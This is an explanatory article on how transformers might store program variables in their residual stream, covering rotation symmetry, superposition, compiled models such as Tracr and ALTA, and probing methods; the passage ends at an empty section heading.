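# Whether trained transformers dedicate specific residual-stream dimensions to program variables

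## What it would mean for a variable to have its own dimensions

A transformer is the type of neural network behind current large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a list of numbers, at each token's position. It alternates between attention layers, which move information from the vectors at some positions to the vectors at others, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which transform each position's vector separately.

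When such a network carries out an algorithm, it has to hold intermediate results between one layer and the next, such as the carry when adding two numbers or the number of brackets still open when checking whether brackets balance. These intermediate results are program variables, and later layers can read them only from the vectors at the token positions. A programmer would give each variable its own slot. Whether training produces anything similar is harder to say, partly because "its own slot" can mean several things.

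### The residual stream

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the vector at each position as a residual stream, a channel through which all the layers communicate. A layer never overwrites this vector. It reads the vector through one matrix, computes something, and adds the result back through another matrix. After L layers the stream at a given position is therefore a sum:

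x_L = x_0 + F_1(x_0) + F_2(x_1) + … + F_L(x_(L−1))

Here x_0 is the token's embedding, the vector the network starts with, and each F is what one layer adds. For an attention layer, F also depends on the streams at other positions. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head often handles only 64 or 128 dimensions, so different heads could easily write to different parts of the stream and never interact.

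A coordinate is one entry of the stream vector x. The coordinate axes form the native basis, in which the computer stores the model's vectors and weights. A direction is any unit vector w, usually a mixture of many coordinates, and the dot product w·x gives the amount of x that lies along it. Directions matter because each row of a reading matrix computes such a dot product, up to scale, so a layer can read a mixture of coordinates as easily as a single one. A subspace consists of all linear combinations of some set of directions. Two subspaces are orthogonal when every direction in one has a zero dot product with every direction in the other.

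### Two variables, two layouts

Suppose a program has two binary variables, a and b, and the residual stream has only two dimensions. The obvious layout puts a in the first coordinate and b in the second. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees changes the vector (a, b) to ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2).

| a | b | Plain layout | Rotated layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
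| 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

The rotation loses no information. In the rotated layout, the dot product with (1, 1)/√2 is a, and the dot product with (−1, 1)/√2 is b. These two directions are orthogonal, so changing one variable doesn't affect the reading of the other.

But neither coordinate corresponds to either variable. The first is 0 both when the variables are both off and when they are both on. The second is 0.71 whether only a or only b is on. Suppose someone tries to switch a off in the state a = 1, b = 0 by overwriting the first coordinate with its value from the state where both variables are off. The result is (0, 0.71), which decodes to a = 1/2 and b = 1/2, a state that the program never reaches.

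Each variable has its own coordinates in the plain layout, but only its own subspace in the rotated layout. Let S be the subspace spanned by the differences between the vectors that the network produces when only the variable's value changes. The variable has its own subspace if S is orthogonal to the corresponding subspace of every other variable. It has its own coordinates if S lies within a few coordinates that no other variable uses. These definitions also cover variables with many values, which may need several dimensions. A decimal digit, for example, could take ten coordinates, one for each possible value.

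Both definitions depend on the choice of program. If the program's variables were the sum and difference of a and b, the rotated layout would give each variable its own dimension, and the plain layout would mix them.

Two further answers are possible. One is superposition, in which variables lie along directions that are not orthogonal, so reading one variable also picks up some of another. The other is that the vector determines a variable's value, but no linear subspace isolates it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) ranks representations on a similar scale. The strictest are basis-aligned representations, in which each feature's direction is a single coordinate axis. The paper's "features" are properties of the input, such as the presence of a colour, whereas the question here concerns the intermediate values of an algorithm, but the geometry is the same.

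### Why the architecture does not choose

The transformer's architecture does not determine whether variables get their own coordinates or only their own subspaces. Elhage and colleagues (2021) pointed out that rotating the residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved this in *SliceGPT*, and *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a compact derivation.

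Write a layer as F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x), where W_in reads from the stream, σ is the nonlinear computation inside the layer, and W_out writes the result back. Let Q be a rotation matrix, so that QᵀQ is the identity. Now replace x by Qx, W_in by W_in Qᵀ and W_out by Q W_out. The new layer computes

Q W_out σ(W_in Qᵀ Q x) = Q W_out σ(W_in x) = Q F(x)

The Qᵀ in the reading matrix cancels the rotation before the nonlinearity acts, so σ receives the same inputs as before. Adding the layer's output to the stream gives Qx + QF(x) = Q(x + F(x)), which is the old stream, rotated. Since every layer adds to the same running sum, the same Q has to apply from the embedding to the final matrix, which turns the stream into scores for the next token. That matrix also includes a factor of Qᵀ, so the scores are unchanged.

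In the toy case, rotating the layout changes a neuron's reading weights but not the function it computes. Suppose an MLP neuron computes "a and b" by taking a + b − 1 and setting negative results to zero. Its reading weights are (1, 1) in the plain layout and a simpler (0, √2) in the rotated one, where √2 times (a + b)/√2 still gives a + b. For a neuron that reads only a, the rotation makes the weights messier, changing them from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71).

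Transformers normalize the stream before each layer uses it, so the argument works only if rotating before normalization gives the same result as rotating after it. The common variant RMSNorm divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, which meets this condition because rotations preserve length. RMSNorm then usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, which does single out coordinates. However, W_in multiplies the result directly, so one can fold the gains into that matrix before rotating.

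LayerNorm, another variant, also subtracts the mean of all the coordinates from each coordinate. This removes the vector's component along the all-ones direction (1, 1, …, 1)/√d, where d is the width of the stream. In two dimensions, with the plain layout, mean subtraction sends the state a = b = 1 to (0, 0), where it is indistinguishable from a = b = 0. With the rotated layout, those two states remain distinct, but a = 1, b = 0 is sent to (0, 0). So an arbitrary rotation can change the output of a LayerNorm network. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this by moving the mean subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream, which yields an equivalent network with RMSNorm. Even without that step, mean subtraction doesn't favor storing a variable in any particular coordinate, because the all-ones direction weights every coordinate equally.

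Engineers rely on this symmetry in working models. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate a model so that its least important dimensions come last, then cut them off. They removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B and kept 99% of its zero-shot performance. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the same symmetry to run language models at 4-bit precision.

If nothing in training broke the symmetry either, a variable would line up with a coordinate only by coincidence. The alternative is a privileged basis, in which the model's native axes carry more meaning than randomly rotated ones would. Trained models seem to have one to some degree. Anthropic's *privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* provisionally attributes this to the Adam optimizer. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found that the native axes of 12 language models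 aligned better than randomly rotated axes with linguistic features, other models and brain responses, but much less well than the axes of the best rotation found.

### More variables than dimensions

Giving each variable its own coordinate or subspace requires at least one dimension per variable, since a space of d dimensions holds at most d mutually orthogonal directions. Superposition fits in more variables by using directions that aren't orthogonal, which causes some interference. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three colours in a plane. Red lies along (1, 0), green along (−1/2, √3/2) and blue along (−1/2, −√3/2), so the three directions are 120 degrees apart and each pair has a dot product of −1/2.

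If the colours are on/off features, each can be read by taking the dot product of the stream with that colour's direction. When only red is on, red reads 1 and the other two read −1/2. Setting negative values to zero, as the ReLU nonlinearity does, recovers the right answer. When red and green are both on, each reads 1/2 and the third colour reads −1, so the right two features still show up, but at half strength. When all three are on, their vectors cancel and the stream holds (0, 0), the same as when all three are off.

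The scheme therefore works when features are sparse, meaning each is rarely on. If each colour is on independently in one input out of twenty, two or more are on together in about 0.7% of inputs, and all three in about one input in 8,000.

Small networks learn layouts like this by themselves. Elhage and colleagues trained their toy models to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones orthogonal dimensions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the two in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

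With more dimensions, the overlaps can be much smaller. For n unit vectors in d dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))). This bound is 1/2 for the three colours, which attain it, and about 0.03 for 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions. Small overlaps still add up when many features are active at once. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that, for the most evenly spread arrangements, a ReLU readout correctly identifies the active features as long as their number stays below the order of √d.

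Program variables may not fit this picture. A carry in addition is active for a large share of inputs, and a running count matters at nearly every position. Such variables are dense, and the toy models represented dense features in orthogonal dimensions. Overlapping the variables has little benefit in a small network with a wide stream and only a handful of them. The pressure to overlap them should be stronger in a language model, where the same stream has to carry everything else the model represents.

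Elhage and colleagues use "superposition" only when there are more features than dimensions, or more exactly when the feature directions are linearly dependent. In a broader sense, the term covers any non-orthogonal directions. If a is stored along (1, 0) and b along (1, 1)/√2, the dot product with (1, 0) gives a + 0.71b, but the dot product with (1, −1) gives exactly a. A well-chosen linear readout can therefore separate these variables even though their directions overlap, which is impossible for the three colours. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) stresses that whether a network counts as having a value in superposition depends on which readouts one allows.

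### Variables that no subspace isolates

Suppose the residual stream holds two bits, p and q, in separate coordinates, and c is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The vector determines c, but no direction separates the c = 0 states, (0, 0) and (1, 1), from the c = 1 states, (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a single threshold. If all four states are equally common, the average vector is the same for c = 0 and c = 1.

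It is debatable whether c is stored here or merely computable from what is stored. Elhage and colleagues note that one can redescribe such encodings as linear encodings of more exotic features, here p and q. They also expect nonlinear encodings to be inefficient for networks, because a layer begins with a linear read and needs extra steps to unpack anything else. This is an intuition about what networks learn, and *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that the stream's additive form does not guarantee it, because each layer's contribution is a nonlinear function of the stream before it. A vector added at one layer therefore changes all the later contributions in ways that the sum does not predict.

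### Reserved slots and reused slots

The layout described so far is for a single layer. Once a layer adds a value to the stream, the value stays there until a component in a later layer deletes it by reading it and writing its negative. A network can therefore reserve dimensions for one variable from the first layer to the last, or clear them and use them for something else.

People who design transformer weights by hand sometimes reserve dimensions for each variable and sometimes reuse them. Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights, reserves a subspace for each variable throughout the network. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), hand constructions typically set each component exactly once when there is no need to save width. Reuse is hard to avoid when the same layers run repeatedly, and values left over from one pass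 would corrupt the next. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) therefore resets intermediate cells to 0, and *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers* (2026) assigns every coordinate a named role and clears the temporary ones before each update.

Reusing a coordinate for different variables at different layers complicates any test for dedication. The variables never interfere, but an analysis that pooled the layers would find an overlap that exists at none of them. Clearing a slot for reuse is much easier when variables have orthogonal subspaces. In the three-colour example, where the directions are not orthogonal, deleting everything along red's direction while only green is on cuts green's reading from 1 to 3/4.

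Trained transformers can learn to delete earlier outputs from the residual stream. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied a four-layer language model with a 512-dimensional stream. The output of one first-layer attention head stayed almost fully present through the second layer. In the third layer, six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of it. When the researchers stopped those six heads from reading the first head's output, 91% of that output remained after the third layer's attention step, compared with 12% normally. The result covers only one head in one small model, and the researchers did not look for a later variable moving into the freed space.

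## How hand-constructed transformers assign dimensions to variables

Researchers write transformer weights by hand, or generate them with a compiler, mainly to get test models whose inner workings they know exactly or to prove that transformers can carry out a certain computation. In both cases, the designer must decide where to store each variable in the residual stream. Designers usually give each variable its own coordinates so that they can build each part of the network separately.

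### RASP

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language) in 2021. It is a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Its variables, called sequence operations or s-ops, have one value at each token position. Two s-ops, `tokens` and `indices`, are built in. For the input "hello", `tokens` is [h, e, l, l, o] and `indices` is [0, 1, 2, 3, 4].

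A program can make new s-ops in two ways. Elementwise operations work on each position separately, as an MLP layer does. For example, `3*indices` gives [0, 3, 6, 9, 12] on a five-token input. The `select` and `aggregate` operations together move information between positions, as an attention head does. `select` compares a value at each position with a value at every position and returns a grid of zeros and ones that marks which positions each position selects. `aggregate` then averages an s-op over the selected positions. If the first position of a three-token input selects only itself, the second selects nothing and the third selects the first two, aggregating [10, 20, 30] gives [10, 0, 15].

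A three-line program called `frac_prevs` computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

- `is_x = (tokens == "x")` is 1 wherever the token is "x" and 0 elsewhere.
- `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` makes each position select itself and everything before it.
- `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages `is_x` over those positions.

### From program to weights

Tracr, the compiler by Lindner and colleagues, turns such a program into transformer weights in six steps.

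1. It traces the program and builds a graph with one node for each operation.
2. It works out which values each s-op can take. This is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are both finite.
3. It translates each node, separately, into a small piece of network. Elementwise operations become MLP blocks, and each pair of `select` and `aggregate` becomes an attention head.
4. It assigns the pieces to layers so that each piece comes after the ones it depends on. The method is heuristic and sometimes uses more layers than necessary.
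5. It builds the residual stream by giving every s-op an orthogonal subspace, which no other s-op uses at any layer.
6. It merges the pieces that share a layer and writes out the weight matrices.

The fifth step lays out the stream as the direct sum of the spaces that the pieces read from and write to, placing those spaces end to end. If s-op v needs k_v dimensions, the width of the stream is the sum of all the k_v. A piece that came out of the third step with a small weight matrix now gets a larger one, padded with zeros for every variable it doesn't use, so changes to those variables can't affect it. Since no two s-ops share any dimensions, no layer has to erase anything.

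Tracr gives each variable its own subspace and aligns that subspace with the coordinates of the residual stream. It translates the program into Craft, an intermediate language in which every basis dimension has a label such as `tokens:a` ("the token is a"). Each label then becomes one coordinate of the stream. Lindner and colleagues call this alignment unrealistic and point out that rotating the compiled model would remove it.

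### A compiled model at work

The compiled `frac_prevs` model has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve coordinates hold the input embedding: a one-hot code for the token (1 in that token's coordinate and 0 in the others), a one-hot code for the position, and a coordinate called `one` that is always 1. The other two coordinates hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

The model has four layers: attention, MLP, attention, MLP. Only the middle two do anything. The others are there because the architecture alternates the two types and starts with attention.

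The example input is x, a, c, x, preceded by a special token that marks the beginning of the sequence. Each cell below lists a coordinate's values at those four tokens, in order. The table leaves out the position code, which doesn't change, and the coordinates for tokens that aren't among the four.

| Coordinate | After the embedding and the first attention layer | After the first MLP | After the second attention layer and the second MLP |
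|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens:x` | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| `tokens:a` | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| `tokens:c` | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| `one` | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| `is_x` | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

The first MLP reads the token code and writes `is_x`. In the second attention layer, the token c has position 2, so it attends to positions 0, 1 and 2. Tracr multiplies the attention scores by 100 before the softmax, which makes the weights on the selected positions almost exactly equal and the rest almost exactly zero. The head therefore averages the `is_x` values 1, 0 and 0, and writes 1/3 into the `frac_prevs` coordinate. When a RASP program selects nothing, the head attends to the beginning marker, because softmax weights have to add up to 1.

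With this layout, one can edit one variable without changing the others. Setting `is_x` to 1 at the token a, just after the first MLP, changes the output from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4, which is what the program would return if the second entry of `is_x` were 1. Setting `tokens:x` to 1 at the same place has no effect on the output, because no later layer reads it. From that layer on, `tokens:x` and `is_x` hold identical values on every ordinary input, so someone who only read the stream couldn't tell which of the two the output depends on.

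### One coordinate or many

The number of coordinates a variable takes depends on its encoding. Tracr gives a categorical variable a one-hot code, with one coordinate for each possible value, and a numerical variable a single coordinate that holds the number. For inputs of up to four tokens, `frac_prevs` can take seven values (0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 1), so a one-hot code would need seven coordinates, while the numerical code needs one.

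The numerical code is more compact, but Tracr's attention heads can only match positions using one-hot codes. Numerical codes are better suited to averaging. A head can copy a one-hot value only if it attends to a single position, because the average of two different one-hot codes isn't one-hot.

Tracr's sorting program needs both kinds of operation. To find where each token should go, it counts the smaller tokens. An attention head attends equally to the beginning marker and the w smaller tokens that `select` picks out, which gives the marker a weight of 1/(1 + w). The next MLP recovers w from that weight and writes the target position as a one-hot code. The second attention layer then matches this code against the position codes and moves the token.

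One-hot codes can waste space because the second compilation step sometimes lists values that a variable never takes, and the coordinates for those values stay at zero on every input. If a head has to match two variables at once, the programmer must first combine them into a single variable whose values are pairs. Combining two ten-valued variables this way adds 100 coordinates.

### ALTA

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024), in *ALTA*, describe a later language and compiler that supports loops. Its compiled models run the same layers repeatedly, and can stop once a chosen variable reaches a given value. An ALTA program begins by declaring its variables, which can be of three types:

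- Categorical variables hold an integer from a limited range, stored as a one-hot code.
- Numerical variables hold a real number in one coordinate.
- Set variables hold a set of integers, stored with a 1 in the coordinate of every member.

One ALTA program computes the parity of a sequence of bits, which is whether it contains an odd number of ones. Each position has a variable `parity`, which starts as the position's own bit, and a variable `done`, which starts as 1 at the first position only. In every pass, two attention heads copy these values from the position on the left into `parity_left` and `done_left`. If the left neighbor is done and the current position isn't, the MLP combines the two parities and sets `done` to 1. On the input 1, 0, 1, the parities after two passes are 1, 1, 0, and the last is the parity of the whole sequence.

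The table follows the last position through the MLP in the second pass. Each variable has two coordinates, one for the value 0 and one for the value 1.

| | `parity` | `parity_left` | `done` | `done_left` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the MLP | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| What the MLP adds | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, −1 |
| After the MLP | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

The position's own bit and its neighbor's parity are both 1, so `parity` becomes 0. Although ALTA reserves separate coordinates for each variable, the MLP also has to clear the two variables copied from the left so that the heads can write to the same coordinates in the next pass.

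The MLP implements the program's seven transition rules, with one hidden neuron per rule. The rule that changed `parity` here applies when `parity` is 1, `parity_left` is 1, `done` is 0 and `done_left` is 1. Its neuron has a weight of 1 on each of the four matching coordinates and a bias of −3, so its activation is 1 when all four conditions hold and 0 otherwise. When the neuron is active, it subtracts 1 from the coordinate for "`parity` is 1" and adds 1 to the coordinate for "`parity` is 0".

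Tracr handles functions of several variables with lookup tables that have an entry for every combination of values, so the tables grow quickly as variables are added. Checking whether five letters spell one of 1,000 known words takes a full table of 26⁵ entries, or about 11.9 million, but 1,000 rules are enough. Shaw and colleagues also wrote a program for SCAN, a benchmark in which models turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The program's variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values, but the compiled MLP has fewer than 2,000 hidden dimensions. This saving is only in the hidden layer, and every value of every categorical variable still has its own coordinate in the residual stream.

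### Slots in expressivity proofs

Theorists also use this kind of layout to prove what transformers can compute. The basic tool is a lemma in *The Transformer Cookbook* about running two transformers side by side. If the two residual streams have d₁ and d₂ dimensions, a single transformer with d₁ + d₂ dimensions can compute both results. It uses the first d₁ coordinates for one model and the rest for the other, and zeros in the weight matrices prevent the two from interacting. The lemma assumes no layer normalization, which would mix them.

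Two recent papers use slots on a larger scale to simulate a word-RAM, an idealized computer whose registers and memory cells each hold a w-bit word. In both, the transformer writes a chain of thought that logs every change to the machine's memory. The text therefore stores the memory's long-term contents, and the residual stream holds only what the current step needs.

*Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) lists every coordinate in its transformer's residual stream. There are 9w + 62 coordinates, where w is the word length in bits, so 16-bit words require 206. Nine fields of 16 coordinates include the two operands, A and B, and four workspace words, X, Y, Z and Q. The other 62 coordinates hold single flags, such as the carry in addition, and one-hot codes for the current token, the next token and the type of operation. Each coordinate is +1 or −1 before and after every attention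 or MLP layer, so a neuron changes it by adding or subtracting 2.

A and B keep their contents once a layer has written them, but the workspace words hold different variables at different layers. With 16-bit words, the model has 38 layers. When an instruction loads a memory cell whose address is in a register, X holds the number of that register after layer 17. Layer 18 copies the register's contents into A and clears X, and layer 19 fetches the memory cell and puts its contents into X. The same 16 coordinates therefore hold a register number after layer 17 and a value from memory after layer 19.

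The second construction, from *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete et al., 2026), gives every word a dedicated w-dimensional subspace, with different subspaces for operands, intermediate addresses and results. One group of layers finds the current instruction, the next copies its operands into their subspaces, an MLP writes the answer into the result subspaces, and a final group outputs it one token at a time. All these layers run at every token, but the subspaces are reliable only at the marker that ends each step. They can hold corrupted values at other tokens, so the output layers copy the results from the most recent marker.

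The width of that first construction grows with the word size. Li and colleagues also describe fixed-width variants that add either vector-valued reasoning steps or a recurrent layer. These variants store a number v in four coordinates, as the vector (v, 1, −v, −1) scaled to a fixed length. The dot product of two such vectors is largest when the numbers are equal, which lets attention look up an exact address. However, the vectors for different numbers are far from orthogonal. The cosine between the vectors for 3 and 4 is 0.997, so telling them apart requires high numerical precision.

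*The Transformer Cookbook* describes another compromise, which gives N positions random, almost orthogonal codes, using a number of coordinates proportional to log N. The table compares the options for a 16-bit variable, which has 65,536 possible values.

| Encoding | Coordinates needed | Are the codes for different values orthogonal? |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 65,536 | Yes |
| Almost orthogonal | Proportional to log N | Nearly |
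| Binary | 16 | Generally not |
| Scaled (v, 1, −v, −1) | 4 | No |
| The number itself | 1 | No |

The overlaps in the lower rows are between different values of one variable. Different variables still have separate slots in these constructions, so this isn't superposition of variables. Anyone measuring overlaps in a trained model would need to distinguish overlap between values of one variable from overlap between variables.

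### From existence to training

These constructions prove that certain weights exist. With the right weights, a transformer with 206 coordinates can simulate a 16-bit word-RAM under Brösamle's form of attention, in which each position retrieves information only from the latest exact match. The proofs don't show that those weights are the only solution or that training would find them. Separate slots make a proof easier because the author can check each component by itself, but gradient descent doesn't require components that can be checked separately.

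Shaw and colleagues tested whether trained transformers learn the programs their compiler can express. They trained several kinds of transformer on the parity task with sequences of up to 20 bits, then tested them on sequences of 21 to 40 bits. The seven-rule program works at any length if it finds the left neighbor by relative position and has enough passes. The trained models behaved more like a program that counts the ones in a single step and then checks whether the count is even. They handled some longer sequences, but failed when a sequence had more ones than any they had seen in training. Trained models also generalized poorly on SCAN, even with 256 encoder and 256 decoder layers, while the compiled program got every example right.

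These experiments concern which algorithm a model learns rather than where it stores variables, but the algorithm affects which variables there are to find. A model that counts ones may not compute a running parity, so a search for that variable's coordinates could fail even if the count had its own coordinate.

Shaw and colleagues got closer to the intended programs when they trained the MLP to reproduce the program's intermediate vectors and compiled all the other weights. They also proved that, under certain conditions, the compiled MLP weights are a local optimum for that kind of training, meaning that slightly changing any single weight increases the loss. Both results take the layout as given, because the target vectors already have a coordinate for each value, so they don't show which layout a model would learn if trained only on inputs and correct answers.

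Tracr and ALTA also leave out the layer normalization used in ordinary transformers, which makes separate coordinates easier to maintain. Suppose one added RMSNorm, with all gains set to 1, before the output of the `frac_prevs` model. The correct answer is 1/2 at both the token a and the final x, but the coordinate would be about 1.04 at a and 0.91 at x, because `is_x` is on at x and makes that vector longer. The two variables would still have separate coordinates, but they would affect each other through the length of the vector.

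*The Transformer Cookbook* suggests storing the negative of every coordinate alongside it, which makes the mean zero, so LayerNorm can only rescale the vector. This doubles the width, and the scale can still vary. Brösamle's construction avoids rescaling under RMSNorm because a vector of +1s and −1s always has a root-mean-square size of exactly 1.

The weights are also unusual in that most are zero. In `frac_prevs`, the matrix that determines what the attention head copies is 14 × 14, and the computation needs only one of its 196 entries, the one from `is_x` to `frac_prevs`. In Brösamle's model with 16-bit words, each neuron takes input from at most 18 of the 206 coordinates. Nothing in ordinary training sets unused weights to exactly zero.

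These models avoid superposition by making the residual stream as wide as the program requires. Lindner and colleagues expect real models to use more compressed representations and to reuse dimensions, and they experimented with compressing their own compiled models. They also warn that the tidy layout can make interpretability methods look better than they are, so success on a compiled model should count only as a minimum requirement. A method that examined one coordinate at a time would find every variable in a Tracr model but could miss all of them in a copy whose residual stream had been rotated.

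## Finding where a variable can be read: probes, sparse readouts and rotation tests

A compiler's labels record which coordinates of the residual stream hold which variable. Nobody has such labels for a trained transformer, so researchers search its activations for variables. They run the model on many inputs, record the residual stream at some layer and token position, and test whether the recorded vectors predict the value a variable should have on each input.

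### Linear probes and their controls

A linear probe predicts the variable with a weighted sum of the coordinates:

v̂ = w·x + c

Here x is the stream vector and v̂ is the predicted value. To fit the probe, researchers choose the weights w and the constant c that minimize the error. For numerical variables, they usually report R², which is 1 when every prediction is exact and 0 when the probe does no better than always predicting the average. Neuroscientists decoded brain recordings this way before machine-learning researchers adopted the method in 2016, according to *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025).

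A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model's computation, such as overfitting. A probe on a 384-dimensional stream has 385 adjustable numbers, enough to fit almost any values on 385 examples, so its accuracy is meaningful only on held-out inputs.

A probe can score well on held-out data by memorizing items that also appear in the training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving each distinct word a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorizing the words. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. When they probed for parts of speech, the second layer of ELMo, an early language model, gave about the same accuracy as a random representation but much higher selectivity.

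In the two-variable example from earlier, a control task would give each of the four states of a and b a random label. A linear probe can fit 14 of the 16 possible labelings perfectly and the other two with 75% accuracy, which averages to 97%. Perfect accuracy on the variable a therefore has a selectivity of only 3 percentage points. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains, a variable may still be present when selectivity is low, but accuracy alone can't establish that.

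Another control is to probe a network with the same architecture but random weights. Such a network computes hundreds of random nonlinear functions of its input, and a probe can approximate many quantities by taking a weighted sum of them. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) reviews studies in which probes decoded substantial information from random features, and recommends comparing trained networks against that baseline.

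Researchers can also fit the same regression to the raw inputs. Suppose a model receives two digits and the variable is their sum. If the stream holds both digits as numbers, a probe for the sum will reach an R² of 1 even if the model never adds them, because the probe does the addition. A regression on the raw digits would also reach 1, which shows that the probe's score is not evidence that the model computed the sum.

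### Accuracy is the same in every rotation

None of these controls shows how the network lays out a variable. A probe reads a perfectly in both of the earlier layouts, with weights (1, 0) in the plain one and (0.71, 0.71) in the rotated one. The same holds for any rotation Q, because

(Qw)·(Qx) = w·x

Every probe on the original stream has an equally accurate counterpart on the rotated one. This remains true with a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights by adding a multiple of Σwᵢ² to the error, because rotations preserve that sum. A measure can only distinguish a variable with its own coordinates from one with its own subspace if its result changes when the axes are rotated. The table compares several measures for variable a, assuming the four states are equally common.

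| Measure | Plain layout | Rotated layout |
|---|---|---|
| R² of the full probe | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of squared weights | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 1 | 1.41 |
| R² of the best one-coordinate probe | 1 | 0.5 |
| Correlation with the best single coordinate | 1 | 0.71 |

### Sparse probes

An L1-penalized probe uses the sum of absolute weights. It minimizes

mean of (v − w·x − c)² + λ Σ|wᵢ|

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, the weights for a are (0.8, 0) in the plain layout and (0.51, 0.51) in the rotated one. Raising λ further shrinks the two rotated weights together until both reach zero, so the penalty never produces a one-coordinate probe there.

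A k-coordinate probe allows at most k nonzero weights, so plotting R² against k shows how many coordinates a readout needs. Finding the best set is hard, because even with k = 3 a 384-dimensional stream offers about 9.4 million choices. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used several shortcuts. One ranked coordinates by how much their average value differed between classes. Another repeatedly refitted the probe, discarding the coordinates with the smallest weights. For small k, they also used an algorithm that provably finds the best set among preselected candidates. They then refitted a probe on the chosen coordinates and scored it on held-out data.

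Correlated coordinates make the selection ambiguous. If two coordinates both hold the variable a, a one-coordinate probe selects one and does not reveal the other. The L1 penalty is the same whether all the weight is on one copy or split between them. Gurnee and colleagues recommend removing the selected coordinates and searching again to find the redundant ones.

The L1 penalty is also sensitive to scale. If the plain layout stored a at a tenth of its size, the probe would need a weight of 10 to read it. At λ = 0.1, the penalty would push that weight to zero, and the probe would miss a variable that has its own coordinate. Rescaling every coordinate to the same standard deviation before fitting avoids this. Scale doesn't affect the best k-coordinate probe if the fit has no other penalty, but it does affect shortcuts that rank coordinates by raw weights or raw differences.

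A probe may need several coordinates even when each stored variable has its own, so needing several isn't necessarily a sign of rotation or superposition. For example, a model that checks brackets might keep the number of opening brackets in one coordinate and the number of closing brackets in another. A probe for the number still open would need both. Gurnee and colleagues raise the same problem for properties such as "living female soccer player", which a model could represent with three separate neurons.

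### The kurtosis of probe weights

Kurtosis summarizes how concentrated a probe's weights are without requiring a choice of k. For d weights with mean w̄, the version that gives 0 for a normal distribution is

K = [(1/d) Σ(wᵢ − w̄)⁴] / [(1/d) Σ(wᵢ − w̄)²]² − 3

With 100 coordinates, K is about 95 if one coordinate has all the weight, 45 if two share it equally and 5 if ten do. A random rotation spreads the weight over all the coordinates. The individual weights are then roughly normally distributed, so K falls to about 0. The measure is useless for the two-dimensional example, where K is −2 whenever the two weights differ and undefined when they are equal.

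Ridge regression, the usual way to get the weights, splits the weight evenly between identical coordinates. A second copy of a variable would therefore lower K from 95 to 45, even though the variable can be read from either copy alone.

Unequal coordinate scales can make a readout look sparse when it isn't. Suppose a ten-dimensional stream holds ten equally important quantities, one per coordinate, and the variable is their sum. If one coordinate stores its quantity at a tenth of the scale of the others, its weight in the readout must be ten times as large. The weights (10, 1, 1, …, 1) have the same kurtosis as (1, 0, 0, …, 0), so by this measure a readout that depends equally on all ten coordinates looks as sparse as one that uses a single coordinate.

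Residual-stream coordinates differ in scale, as Caples and Neuhaus (2024) describe in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*. For this reason, de Varda and colleagues standardize every coordinate before fitting the ridge regression. They then compare the kurtosis with its values under ten random rotations. However, standardizing makes a coordinate that barely varies count as much as any other, even if its variation is too small to matter to later layers.

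### Reading directions and storage directions

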